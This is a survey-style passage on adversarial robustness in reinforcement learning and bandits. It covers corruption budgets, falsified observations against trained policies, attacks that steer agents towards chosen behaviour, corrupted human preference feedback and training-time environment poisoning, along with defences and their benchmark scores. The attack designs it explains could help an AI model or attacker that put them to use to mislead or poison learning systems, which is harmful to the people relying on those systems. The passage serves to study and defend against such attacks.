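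Oki and Sakaue's algorithm does not need to know $C$ in advance. When it infers that one product is worth more than another, it records this as an arrow in a graph. Uncorrupted choices cannot produce a cycle of arrows, so the algorithm restarts when it finds one. For $d$ products, its regret is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$, regardless of the number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) achieves regret of order $d + C$ under a different measure of corruption.

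### Corrupted episodes

In episodic reinforcement learning, the attacker may corrupt the dynamics as well as the rewards. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee for this case. One fixed MDP governs most episodes, but the adversary can substitute any MDP in $C$ of them. Early corruption especially harms standard algorithms, which rely on the first episodes for exploration.

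Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log T$ learners side by side. Learner $j$ keeps the data from each episode with probability about $2^{-j}$, so if $2^j$ is at least $C$, its data contain at most about one corrupted episode on average. Such learners are hard to mislead but slow, because they discard most of their data. They supervise the faster learners by ruling out actions that their own data show to be bad. The resulting regret is of order $C\sqrt T + C^2$, ignoring the size of the problem. Lykouris and colleagues first define regret against a demanding comparator, the best policy for each episode's own MDP, corrupted or not. They then bound this regret by clean regret plus $CK$, since an episode of $K$ steps can add at most $K$ to the regret.

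*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the product of $C$ and $\sqrt T$ from the regret bound, but its algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. It also measures corruption by the total size of the changes instead of the number of corrupted episodes, so a slight change counts less than a drastic one. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved a bound of order $\sqrt T + C$ with an efficient algorithm, and this bound matches a known lower bound. The table shows each bound for a million episodes, with constants dropped and rewards scaled so that regret cannot exceed a million.

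| Bound on clean regret | $C = 100$ | $C = 1{,}000$ | $C = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: $C\sqrt T + C^2$ | 110,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues: $\sqrt T + C^2$ | 11,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues: $\sqrt T + C$ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues' method does not require knowing $C$. Like Jin and colleagues, they run several copies of an algorithm, each tuned to a different level of corruption. A copy tuned to a high level is safe but has more regret when there is little corruption. The method picks a copy at random in each episode and compares the copies' results over time. If a copy does worse than its guarantee allows, the true corruption must exceed the level that copy was tuned to, and the method stops relying on it.

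The additive bound is harder to achieve when the learner generalises between states. Wei and colleagues show that a straightforward robust version of LSVI-UCB can have regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$. For a budget $C$ of 1,000 and $T$ of one million episodes, that is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 under the additive bound $\sqrt T + C$. They obtain the additive bound for linear MDPs, but only with a computationally inefficient algorithm.

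Clean and corrupted regret differ here too. Let $C^L$ be the total change to the losses and $C^P$, again, the change to the dynamics. Jin and colleagues point out that clean regret of order $\sqrt T + C^P + C^L$ is unavoidable, whereas they bound corrupted regret by order $\sqrt T + C^P$ however much the losses change. The two regrets differ by at most order $C^P + C^L$, so the corrupted bound again implies the clean one. If the attacker changes only the losses, by an amount of order $T$, the clean bound is also of order $T$ and guarantees nothing, while the corrupted bound is still of order $\sqrt T$.

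Ito's square-root dependence on corruption also holds for losses. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, obtain corrupted regret of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$ when one policy is clearly best and the dynamics are fixed, where $U$ is the bound without corruption and grows only as $\log^2 T$. Their algorithm adjusts the action probabilities separately at each state, and its regret is also lower when losses are small or change slowly. Jin and colleagues have a similar bound that allows corrupted dynamics, but it still includes $C^P$ in full, and the learner has to know $C^P$.

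A budget is a poor description of an attacker that controls one weak point completely, such as a single router in a network. If it can change the dynamics drastically at one step of every episode, $C$ is of order $T$ and all these bounds become useless. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, therefore limit where the attacker can act instead of how much it can change. It can set the dynamics freely at $\Lambda$ fixed steps, and losses everywhere. If those steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, corrupted regret against the best history-dependent policy is at most of order

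$$K\sqrt{(SA)^{\Lambda+1}\,T},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and logarithms are left out. With five states, four actions and one vulnerable step, this bound improves on the trivial one after about 400 episodes, compared with about $10^{13}$ for a ten-step episode whose dynamics are all adversarial. A learner that does not know which steps are vulnerable can still achieve regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$.

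### What it costs to defeat a robust learner

An additive bound puts a minimum price on a successful attack. Suppose a learner's clean regret is at most $a(\sqrt T + C)$ for some constant $a$. To cause a regret of $\epsilon T$, the attacker needs

$$C \ge \frac{\epsilon T}{a} - \sqrt T,$$

which is of order $T$. With $a = 1$, causing an average regret of 0.1 over a million episodes takes a budget of at least 99,000.

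The low-budget attacks that work against any no-regret learner are consistent with this because those attackers act after seeing the agent's choice. In the earlier example with two arms, the attacker lowered the reward by 0.5 on each of the agent's 1,000 pulls of arm 1, for a total of 500. If it had to act before each pull, it would have to alter arm 1's reward in all 10,000 rounds, for a total of 5,000. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that acting afterwards also defeats randomisation, because the attacker doesn't have to guess what the agent will do.

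A learner that knows the budget $C$ can defend against this stronger attacker by widening its margins of error. False rewards totalling $C$ can shift the average of $n$ pulls by at most $C/n$, so the learner adds $C/n$ to its margin of error and drops an arm only when it is clearly worse even with the wider margin. Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that the resulting regret is at most of order $\sqrt{NT\log T} + NC$ for $N$ arms. The factor $N$ in the $NC$ term is unavoidable because the attacker can make the best arm look ordinary whenever the learner pulls it, until the budget runs out. The learner doesn't know which arm is best, so it has to pull every arm about $C$ times to exhaust the budget.

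A learner that does not know the budget is much more vulnerable. Wang, Zuo and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that if such a learner has regret $R$ without an attack, some attack with a budget of order $R$ makes its regret linear. A learner with the usual $\sqrt T$ regret can therefore fail at a budget of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reaches the same conclusion, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits, where an arm's average reward is a linear function of its features. The best additive bound for a learner with $\sqrt T$ regret is of order $\sqrt{NT} + NC^2$.

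Designing a learner to withstand a large corruption budget adds regret when nobody attacks, as does making it learn more slowly. With two arms and a million rounds, a learner designed for a budget of 10,000 has a regret bound of order 20,000, compared with about 1,400 for an ordinary learner.

Chen and colleagues find a similar difference in episodic reinforcement learning. With $C^r$ as the total change to rewards, their bound is of order $\sqrt T + (C^P + C^r)^2$ if the attacker sees the agent's policy and actions before acting. If the attacker must act first, the bound is of order $\sqrt T + (1 + C^P)(C^P + C^r)$, which is linear in the budget when the attacker alters only rewards.

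*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies an attacker that acts second in linear bandits with $d$ features, where the true rewards also change adversarially. An earlier algorithm had clean regret of order $\sqrt{d^3T} + dC$, where $C$ is the attacker's budget, and the new algorithm comes close to the lower bound of order $d\sqrt T + dC$. The learner must know $C$ to have such a guarantee, because otherwise a budget of order $d\sqrt T$ would be enough to defeat it.

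*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the budget to human preferences. The agent learns its reward function from people's comparisons between pairs of outcomes, and the attacker can flip up to $C$ of their answers after seeing them. The algorithm limits the weight of each comparison so that $C$ flipped answers can shift the estimated rewards only by an amount proportional to $C$. This algorithm too needs an upper bound on $C$ to set that limit.

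## Falsified observations against a trained policy

Once training ends, an agent usually runs one fixed policy. An attacker can no longer poison its learning but can still falsify what it observes, for example by altering a stop sign so that a driverless car misclassifies it as a speed limit sign. All the harm comes from the agent taking an action that suits the false observation instead of the true state, since the attack doesn't change the road or the rewards.

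### The attacker's own decision problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models such an attack. At each step, the environment is in a true state $s$, and the attacker picks a false observation $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, which usually contains only states close to $s$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the next state and reward depend on that action and the true state $s$.

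If the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its state is the true state, its action is the choice of false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the strongest attack, $\tilde V$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big],$$

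where $p$ gives the transition probabilities. Because the formula includes the value of the next state, the attacker may let the agent do well now in order to lead it somewhere worse. The attacker gains nothing by randomising.

McMahan and colleagues extend this construction to attacks on states, actions and rewards by including in the attacker's state what has happened so far in the time step. The attacker can plan its attack if it knows the environment and the policy, or learn one with reinforcement learning if it knows neither.

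Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with neural networks. Their attacker treats the victim as part of the environment, so it needs no access to the victim's parameters. They tested it on standard MuJoCo tasks in which simulated robots learn to walk or run. An agent controlling the four-legged Ant scored 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack nearly stopped it, reducing its score to 268. The learned attack made it walk backwards and score −872.

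A learned attack only approximates the strongest one, so an agent that resists it may still fail against a better attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, in which a learned component chooses how the victim's behaviour should change and an optimiser then finds a false observation that produces the change. In tests by Liu, Deng and colleagues (*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, 2024), an Ant agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist attacks scored 3,765 against their 2021 attack but only 220 against PA-AD.

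### Performance drop

A policy's performance drop is its value without the attack minus its value under attack. The first value doesn't depend on the attack, so by the fixed-comparator test, the attack that minimises the policy's return also maximises the drop. In the Ant experiment, the learned attack left the lowest return of the six attacks and therefore caused the largest drop, 6,559.

Policies can rank differently by their score under attack than by how much the attack lowers their score. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained several agents for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. One agent, whose training penalised it for changing its action when the observation changed slightly, scored 3,632 without an attack and 3,028 under the worst of the attacks. Another, which had a memory and trained against a learned attacker as well as under a similar penalty, scored 6,157 and 4,806. The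 second agent scored much higher in both conditions, but its score fell by 1,351, compared with 604 for the first.

An agent can avoid a performance drop by ignoring its observations. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a small example with three states and two actions. In state 1, only the second action gives a reward of 1, and it moves the agent to state 2. The first gives no reward and leaves the agent in state 1. In states 2 and 3, only the first action gives a reward, and it moves the agent between them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states. The table gives values from state 1.

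| Policy | No attack | Strongest attack | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action for the observed state | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Coin flip at every step | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies have the same performance drop, although one earns 50 and the other earns nothing.

A defender can avoid the useless policy by maximising value minus some multiple $\beta$ of the performance drop. If $V$ is the value without an attack and $U$ is the value under the strongest one, then

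$$V - \beta(V - U) = (1-\beta)V + \beta U.$$

For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two values. At $\beta = 1$ the unattacked value cancels, and the defender maximises worst-case return. In the example, the coin flip scores higher than the first policy once $\beta$ exceeds 1/2, and always taking the first action never scores highest. With $\beta$ above 1, the defender may prefer a policy that is worse both with and without an attack. On the hundred trips, a defender with $\beta$ above 4/3 would prefer the third route, which loses 60 either way, to the policy that loses 20 unattacked and 50 when misled.

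Many defences reduce the performance drop indirectly, by training the policy to act similarly on similar observations. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper justifies this with a bound. The performance drop is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \times \text{(largest change in action probabilities)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and the last factor is the total variation distance between the action distributions for a state and for its worst permitted disguise. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no drop can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when an attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%. It gives a direction for training more than a guarantee.

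Finding the best defence is harder than finding the best attack. In Zhang and colleagues' example, always taking the first action earns 100 from states 2 and 3 under any attack but nothing from state 1, so a defender has to give up reward from some starting states to gain it from others. They prove that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation is best from every state. McMahan and colleagues show that when attackers can falsify observations, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

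Memory helps a policy resist these attacks, because successive false observations have to be consistent with each other. In a small grid with traps, the 2021 attack repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. A policy with only eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the same attack.

### Minimising regret directly

Belaire and colleagues call the performance drop regret and make it the main objective of their defence. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all attacks. Both values in their definition of regret start from the agent's first observation, because the agent never learns the true state.

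Standard reinforcement learning cannot optimise this objective because the objective lacks "optimal substructure", meaning that the best plan for the whole task need not contain the best plan for its later parts. Suppose the agent normally reaches junction X, but one false observation at the start sends it to junction Y, where it earns 3. At X it can choose action $a$, which earns 10 with or without an attack, or action $b$, which earns 5 without an attack and 3 with one.

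Measured from X, action $a$ is better because its performance drop is 0, while that of action $b$ is 2. Measured from the start, a policy that uses $a$ can fall from 10 to 3, a drop of 7, while a policy that uses $b$ can fall only from 5 to 3, a drop of 2. A defender that minimises the drop from the start therefore chooses $b$. This gives up 5 points at X, where the attacker could have done no harm, and the worst-case return is still 3.

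Belaire and colleagues replace the performance drop with an approximation called Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret (CCER). Let $N(z)$ be the set of true states that an attacker could have disguised as observation $z$. Then

$$\delta(z) = R(z,\pi(z)) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,\pi(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\delta(z')\big],$$

where $z'$ is the next state that would follow if $z$ were true. At each step, the agent asks how much reward its action could lose if the observation were false. Suppose a car sees a gap of 10 metres ahead. Accelerating pays 1 if the gap really is 10 metres and −5 if it is 8, which gives a regret of 6 for that step. Holding back pays 0.7 in both cases and has no regret.

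CCER has optimal substructure. It adds up a fixed cost for each observation and action, so minimising it means solving an ordinary MDP with costs in place of rewards. The agent can also train without an attacker.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the recursion follows the unattacked path. If a false observation doesn't reduce the immediate reward but sends the car towards a cliff, CCER does not count the fall. It can also penalise rewards that no attack could take away. In the three-state example, each action earns no reward in at least one state, and the attacker can disguise any state as any other. For every deterministic policy, CCER then equals the unattacked value, so minimising it means earning as little as possible. The attacker has unusual freedom in that example, and the worst neighbouring reward is a more sensible guide when neighbourhoods are small, such as a slight error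 in another car's position.

Belaire and colleagues built three algorithms around CCER:

- RAD-DRN trains a network to predict cumulative CCER for each action and then takes the action with the lowest prediction. It samples ten nearby states to estimate the worst reward.
- RAD-PPO adjusts the policy directly, using a standard policy-gradient method. Actions with less CCER than average become more likely.
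- RAD-CHT trains agents and attackers in levels, starting with random behaviour. At each level, the attacker minimises the average return of agents from lower levels, and the agent minimises CCER against a mix of lower-level attackers.

Minimising CCER alone can make an agent too cautious, so RAD-DRN adds a network that learns to maximise $V - \beta\delta$ over 500 unattacked episodes. For each observation, this network can choose only the action that maximises value or the one that minimises CCER. It is meant to take risks where neighbouring states have similar rewards and to be careful elsewhere. Because CCER approximates the true performance drop, the objective is only roughly an average of attacked and unattacked value. In the three-state example it becomes $(1-\beta)V$, so any $\beta$ below 1 restores the policy whose value an attacker can reduce to zero.

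### Results in driving, robotics and games

Belaire and colleagues compared their algorithms with several earlier defences. RADIAL trains the policy to keep its action steady under small changes to its observations. CARRL chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, and WocaR trains the policy to have a high worst-case return. The table gives average scores in three simulated driving tasks, without an attack and under a learned attacker.

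| Defence | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.6 → 2.4 | 10.3 → 5.3 | 10.0 → 2.4 |
| CARRL | 24.4 → 4.9 | 9.8 → 9.8 | 8.0 → 7.5 |
| WocaR | 21.5 → 6.2 | 6.8 → 6.1 | 10.0 → 9.5 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 → 22.7 | 10.4 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 → 20.6 | 9.2 → 9.0 | 9.9 → 9.7 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 → 21.1 | 9.8 → 9.1 | 4.5 → 4.5 |

The advantage on the highway is large. On the roundabout, CARRL did better than all three regret-based methods under this attack, although it fell to 5.9 under a different one. At the intersection, RAD-CHT illustrates the problem with performance drop, because its score hardly changed under attack but was less than half of WocaR's.

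The differences were smaller on the MuJoCo robots, where the attacker chose the false observation that changed the agent's action the most. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RAD-CHT scored 2,910 and RAD-PPO 2,783, compared with 2,401 for RADIAL and 1,510 for WocaR. On Walker2d, RAD-PPO and WocaR both scored about 3,900, and RAD-CHT scored 4,228.

In the Atari game RoadRunner, RAD-PPO scored 33,960 under a learned attack and WocaR scored 25,570. In Pong, where the highest score is 21, RADIAL scored 21.0, RAD-PPO 20.8 and RAD-DRN 14.0 under an attack that used the victim's gradients. Belaire and colleagues explain that RAD-DRN scored lower because most actions in Pong bring the same immediate reward, so the algorithm has few differences to learn from.

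The learned attackers in these tests minimised return. This objective is equally suitable for testing a defence built on performance drop, because each victim's policy was already fixed. The attackers were weaker than they could have been, however, because Belaire and colleagues let them falsify only every second observation in the driving tasks and every fifth in Atari, to avoid too many outright failures.

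A later test with PA-AD was less favourable to minimising regret, which brought almost no advantage over maximising worst-case return against this attacker. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) reports average scores of 4,233 for RAD and 4,148 for WocaR on HalfCheetah, and 2,403 for RAD and 2,387 for WocaR on Hopper. WocaR was slightly ahead on Walker2d and Ant.

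Belaire and colleagues also argue that regularisation makes successful attacks rarer but no less harmful. In a highway example, they report that a carefully timed attack changed RADIAL's action in 5% of attempts and RAD-CHT's in 60%, yet RADIAL scored 4.2 and RAD-CHT 20.1. The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because the comparison used six attempts against RADIAL and eight against RAD-CHT. Since 5% of six is less than one attempt, the percentages are presumably averages over several runs.

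### Beliefs about the true state

CCER uses the worst case for every observation. In their later paper, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham have the agent form a belief, which is a probability for each state that the observation might conceal. Their adversarial counterfactual error is still a drop in performance, $V(s_o) - U(b)$, where $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the observation $s_o$ is true and there is no attacker, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack given the belief $b$.

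They approximate this error with a recursion like the one for CCER:

$$\delta(s_o,b) = R(s_o,\pi) - R(b,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big].$$

Here $R(b,\pi)$ is the average reward over the states the agent considers possible, used in place of the worst reward among them. The approximation is off by at most $\gamma K \Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the policy's highest value and $\Xi$ is an upper bound on how much the attack changes the distribution of what the agent sees next. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $K$ can be as high as 100, and the guarantee is then trivial once $\Xi$ exceeds about 0.01.

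The agent forms beliefs about the true state by reasoning about what an attacker would want. One method, A2B, gives more weight to states in which the agent would have acted very differently, because disguising those states changes its behaviour most. Another, A3B, also considers which other disguises the attacker could have used. If the attacker could have given a candidate state a far more disruptive disguise, it would probably have done so, so the agent gives that state less weight.

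Training maximises unattacked value while minimising the error. On the highway task, A3B scored 23.8 without an attack and 23.2 with one, compared with 21.0 and 20.6 for RAD. It also scored higher against PA-AD, with 4,931 on Walker2d compared with 3,864 for RAD.

### Adapting to an unknown attacker

All these defences choose one policy before the attacker appears. Liu, Deng and colleagues object that such a policy has to be cautious even when attacks are weak or absent. Their method, PROTECTED, prepares several policies and learns which to use from the returns of past episodes. It aims for low regret over $T$ episodes, measured against the best fixed policy for the attacks that occurred. This baseline changes with the attack, whereas the performance drop is measured from the policy's value without an attack.

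Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always keep regret against all possible policies sublinear in $T$ and polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the attacker can disguise each state as only one other. Their proof uses pairs of states with very different dynamics and rewards, so it may not apply when similar observations always mean similar situations.

PROTECTED therefore competes only with a small prepared set. It treats each policy as an arm of a bandit and uses EXP3 to choose one for each episode. With $n$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps, the average regret against the best of them is at most

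$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about a fifth of the highest possible return. Regret against all policies can be larger by up to the gap between the best of all policies and the best policy in the set, measured against the attacker that makes this gap largest.

To build the set, the method searches for a new policy and an attack under which that policy beats every existing one by as much as possible. The attacker in this search maximises regret, so the attack must make the existing policies fail while still letting the new one succeed. The method then adds the new policy and repeats the search. It can leave out any policy that a random mix of existing ones matches against every attacker. In some problems with only two states and two actions, the set needs at least $2^H$ policies to come within 1/4 of the best return against every attacker. On the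 MuJoCo robots, three to five policies were enough to outperform earlier defences under PA-AD.

With five policies, PROTECTED scored 6,319 on Walker2d without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR. But on HalfCheetah, WocaR scored higher under the 2021 learned attack, 5,365 to 5,089.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Belaire and colleagues report that PA-ATLA-PPO, an agent trained against PA-AD, scored 6,289 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 3,414 under random noise. Liu, Deng and colleagues report the same unattacked score but 6,215 under random noise of the same nominal size.

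An attacker that wants to minimise this agent's return should look for one attack that works against every policy in the set, since the agent will otherwise find the policy that performs best under attack. If the attacker keeps using that one attack, the agent's average regret tends to zero while its loss stays high.

PROTECTED takes up to about 800 episodes to adapt. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham object that a driverless car cannot adapt after a catastrophe. When they tested PROTECTED with adaptation switched off, its score on HalfCheetah under PA-AD fell from 4,411 to 2,331. Under PA-AD, their own method, A3B, scored higher than this non-adaptive version on all four robots but lower than the adaptive version on three of them. PROTECTED is therefore better suited to systems that can survive many bad episodes, such as a recommender, than to systems that cannot survive one.

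### Pessimism in training and in use

A defender concerned only with worst-case return can also assume the worst case at every step. In a method by Sun and Zheng, the agent tracks the set of true states consistent with its past observations and actions, and chooses the action whose lowest predicted value over that set is highest. The agent applies this rule both when learning its predictions and when acting on them.

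In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the two uses by training a variant, PB-GT, that collects data under attack with the pessimistic rule but learns ordinary predictions. They tested both sets of predictions with the pessimistic rule and with a greedy rule, which treats the observation as the true state. One test used a five-by-five grid with rewards of −1 for each step, +10 for gold and −10 for a bomb. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell, and an episode ended after at most 1,000 steps. The table gives average returns over 500 runs, with attackers trained against each combination of predictions and rule.

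| Predictions | Rule when acting | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 |
| PB-GT | Pessimistic | −732 | −611 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −435 |

These averages understate how well the pessimistic rule performs, because only its attackers could see which states the agent still considered possible. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore also recorded each agent's worst result across tests against 21 learned attackers and a test with no attack. By that measure, the pessimistic rule beat the greedy one in 90% of runs with pessimistic predictions and in 76% with PB-GT's predictions. Pessimistic training added a smaller gain. PB-GT with the greedy rule did about as well as ordinary Q-learning, so training on attacked data made little difference by itself.

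The fully pessimistic agent has a performance drop of −252, which means that on average it did better under attack than without one. In more than half of the runs, its worst result came with no attacker. Without an attack, it still had to allow for three or four possible cells at a time. Some of these were often close to the bomb, and in 70% of episodes the agent wandered until time ran out. A defender who ranked agents by performance drop would place this one far above ordinary Q-learning, whose drop is about 620.

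Caution lowered the score without an attack much less on a continuous version of the grid with smaller perturbations. The pessimistic agent scored 3.7 without an attack and 2.0 under an attack matched to its rule, while ordinary Q-learning scored 4.1 and −20.8. In a smaller comparison of five runs on the continuous grid, pessimistic training did not measurably improve on using the rule only when acting.

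The experiment also shows that testing against a weak attacker can easily make a defence look better than it is. On the original grid, the fully pessimistic agent scored −159 against attackers that could see only the true state, but −435 against attackers that could also see the agent's set of possible states. When a victim has memory, the attacker's decision problem has to include what the victim remembers.

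### Attacks aimed at specific behaviour

Some attackers do not care about the victim's return. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker that minimises return keeps the robot away from the coins, but a more dangerous attacker might steer it into a bomb. If the reward function has no penalty for bombs, both attacks may look equally bad. Bai and colleagues argue that rewards are often too crude to express safety requirements, so an evaluation based only on return can miss the attacks that matter most.

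Like the seller who targets a recommender system, an attacker may leave the victim's return unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who steers driverless cars past a particular shop. If the detour takes no longer than the usual route, the attack will not show up as a loss or a drop in performance.

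Such an attack is no harder to compute than one that minimises return. In McMahan and colleagues' framework, the attacker receives a reward of 1 whenever the victim takes the action that a target policy would take. Bai and colleagues' attacker learns its target from human judgements about which of two short clips shows the desired behaviour. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, the attack produced that behaviour in 73% to 91% of episodes, whereas random noise never did. Yamabe and colleagues' attacker imitates demonstrations, and one version does not need to see the victim's actions.

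The defender usually doesn't know the target. Yamabe and colleagues argue that defences based on regret or on guaranteed return are less effective here for that reason, and they derive a bound that holds for any target. Let $G$ be how much an attack raises the attacker's own total reward, and let $\bar R$ be the most the attacker can earn in one step. Then

$$G^2 \le 2\bar R^2 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\nu)\big],$$

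where $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy $\pi$ as altered by the attack, and the last term measures how much the attack changes the victim's action probabilities at step $t$. Steady behaviour therefore limits targeted attackers as well as those that minimise return. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early steps the most weight, because an early diversion affects everything that follows.

The defence penalises sensitivity to small changes in observation most heavily at the start of an episode and relaxes the penalty later. Compared with a constant penalty, this raised performance on the original task by 28.2% with similar robustness. For a policy that ignores its observations, both the performance drop and the right-hand side of the bound are zero, so the training objective must also reward success at the original task.

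## Hiding the true dynamics during training

An attacker can also falsify the dynamics only during training. In the attack by Lu and colleagues, the victim learns a policy in a false environment and then runs it unchanged in the real one. They wanted an attack whose damage no defence can undo, even if the victim knows exactly how the attacker operates, and they call the result "invincible".

In their example of an air war, side B wants to know whether side A has a strong air defence system, and starts with even odds. B sends probing drones (the training) and later launches its main attack (the test). If A always shows the probes the opposite of the truth, switching its system off if it has one and borrowing one if it doesn't, then B can recover the truth by reversing what it sees, provided it knows A is doing this. A does better to show the probes a working defence with probability 1/2, whatever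 it really has, and keep to that choice throughout the training. B's odds then stay even after the probes.

In general, nature draws a true transition kernel $X$ from a set of candidates, and $X$ stays the same through training and deployment. The attacker then draws a false kernel $Y$ with probability $P(Y \mid X)$, and the victim trains on $Y$. The victim knows the prior probability of each $X$ and knows $P(Y \mid X)$. Lu and colleagues contrast this with attacks such as the one in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, which deterministically replaces the true kernel with one that favours a target policy. A victim who knows the replacement rule may be able to infer the true kernel from the false one.

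Randomness is not essential, though. If A never shows the probes a defence, its rule is deterministic, but B still learns nothing from it. A victim can reverse a substitution only if different true kernels produce different false ones.

### How many bits get through

Information theory measures how much the victim can learn. The entropy of $X$ is the victim's uncertainty before training, in bits:

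$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

Two equally likely kernels have an entropy of 1 bit, and $N$ equally likely kernels have $\log_2 N$ bits. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the victim has seen $Y$. The difference is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

which is the number of bits that training reveals about the true kernel. The table shows how it varies in the air defence example.

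| How often A shows the opposite of the truth | Bits B learns | Error rate of B's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 10% |
| Always | 1 | 0% |

Lying more than half the time helps B, because B can then bet against what it sees.

Lu and colleagues' attacker chooses its probabilities to minimise $I(X;Y)$, subject to a budget on the average cost of replacing one kernel with another. The form of this problem comes from rate-distortion theory, where the goal is to find the fewest bits a compressed signal needs to keep the average distortion below some limit. Here the cost of the attack takes the place of the distortion.

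A learner can face a similar trade-off, accepting some regret so that it needs fewer bits of information. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) presents an agent designed for problems too complex to solve fully. The agent looks for an action that is good enough and takes few bits to identify, by minimising the bits required plus a penalty for the expected squared shortfall in reward. The attacker instead withholds bits from the learner to cause regret.

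### From a wrong guess to regret

Lu and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true kernel. They take the gap in value at the starting state where it is largest, then average over the draws of $X$ and $Y$.

The lower bound assumes that no two candidate kernels share an optimal policy. It also assumes that there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that, under any kernel, every policy other than the optimal one falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the optimal value from at least one starting state. The proof then treats the victim's policy as a guess about the kernel.

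1. If the victim's policy is optimal for one of the candidates, take that candidate as the guess. Otherwise, take the candidate whose optimal policy is closest in value.
2. If the guess is wrong, the victim's policy cannot be the optimal one for the true kernel, since the guess would then have been right. The regret in that case is more than $\epsilon$.
3. The average regret $R$ is therefore at least $\epsilon$ times the probability that this guess is wrong.
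4. No method of guessing $X$ from $Y$ has a lower error rate than the best one. If $P_e$ is the error rate of the best guess, then

$$R \ge \epsilon P_e.$$

If training leaves the victim unable to identify the kernel, its policy must sometimes be wrong, no matter which learning algorithm it uses or how much computing power it has.

### Fano's inequality

To turn this into a bound in bits, Lu and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be when uncertainty remains. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as two questions that would settle the truth once someone has made a guess. The first is whether the guess is right, and its answer carries at most $H_2(P_e)$ bits, where $H_2$ is the entropy of an event with that probability. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction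 $P_e$ of the time, one of the $N$ candidates is out, so at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits remain. Together the answers must cover all the remaining uncertainty:

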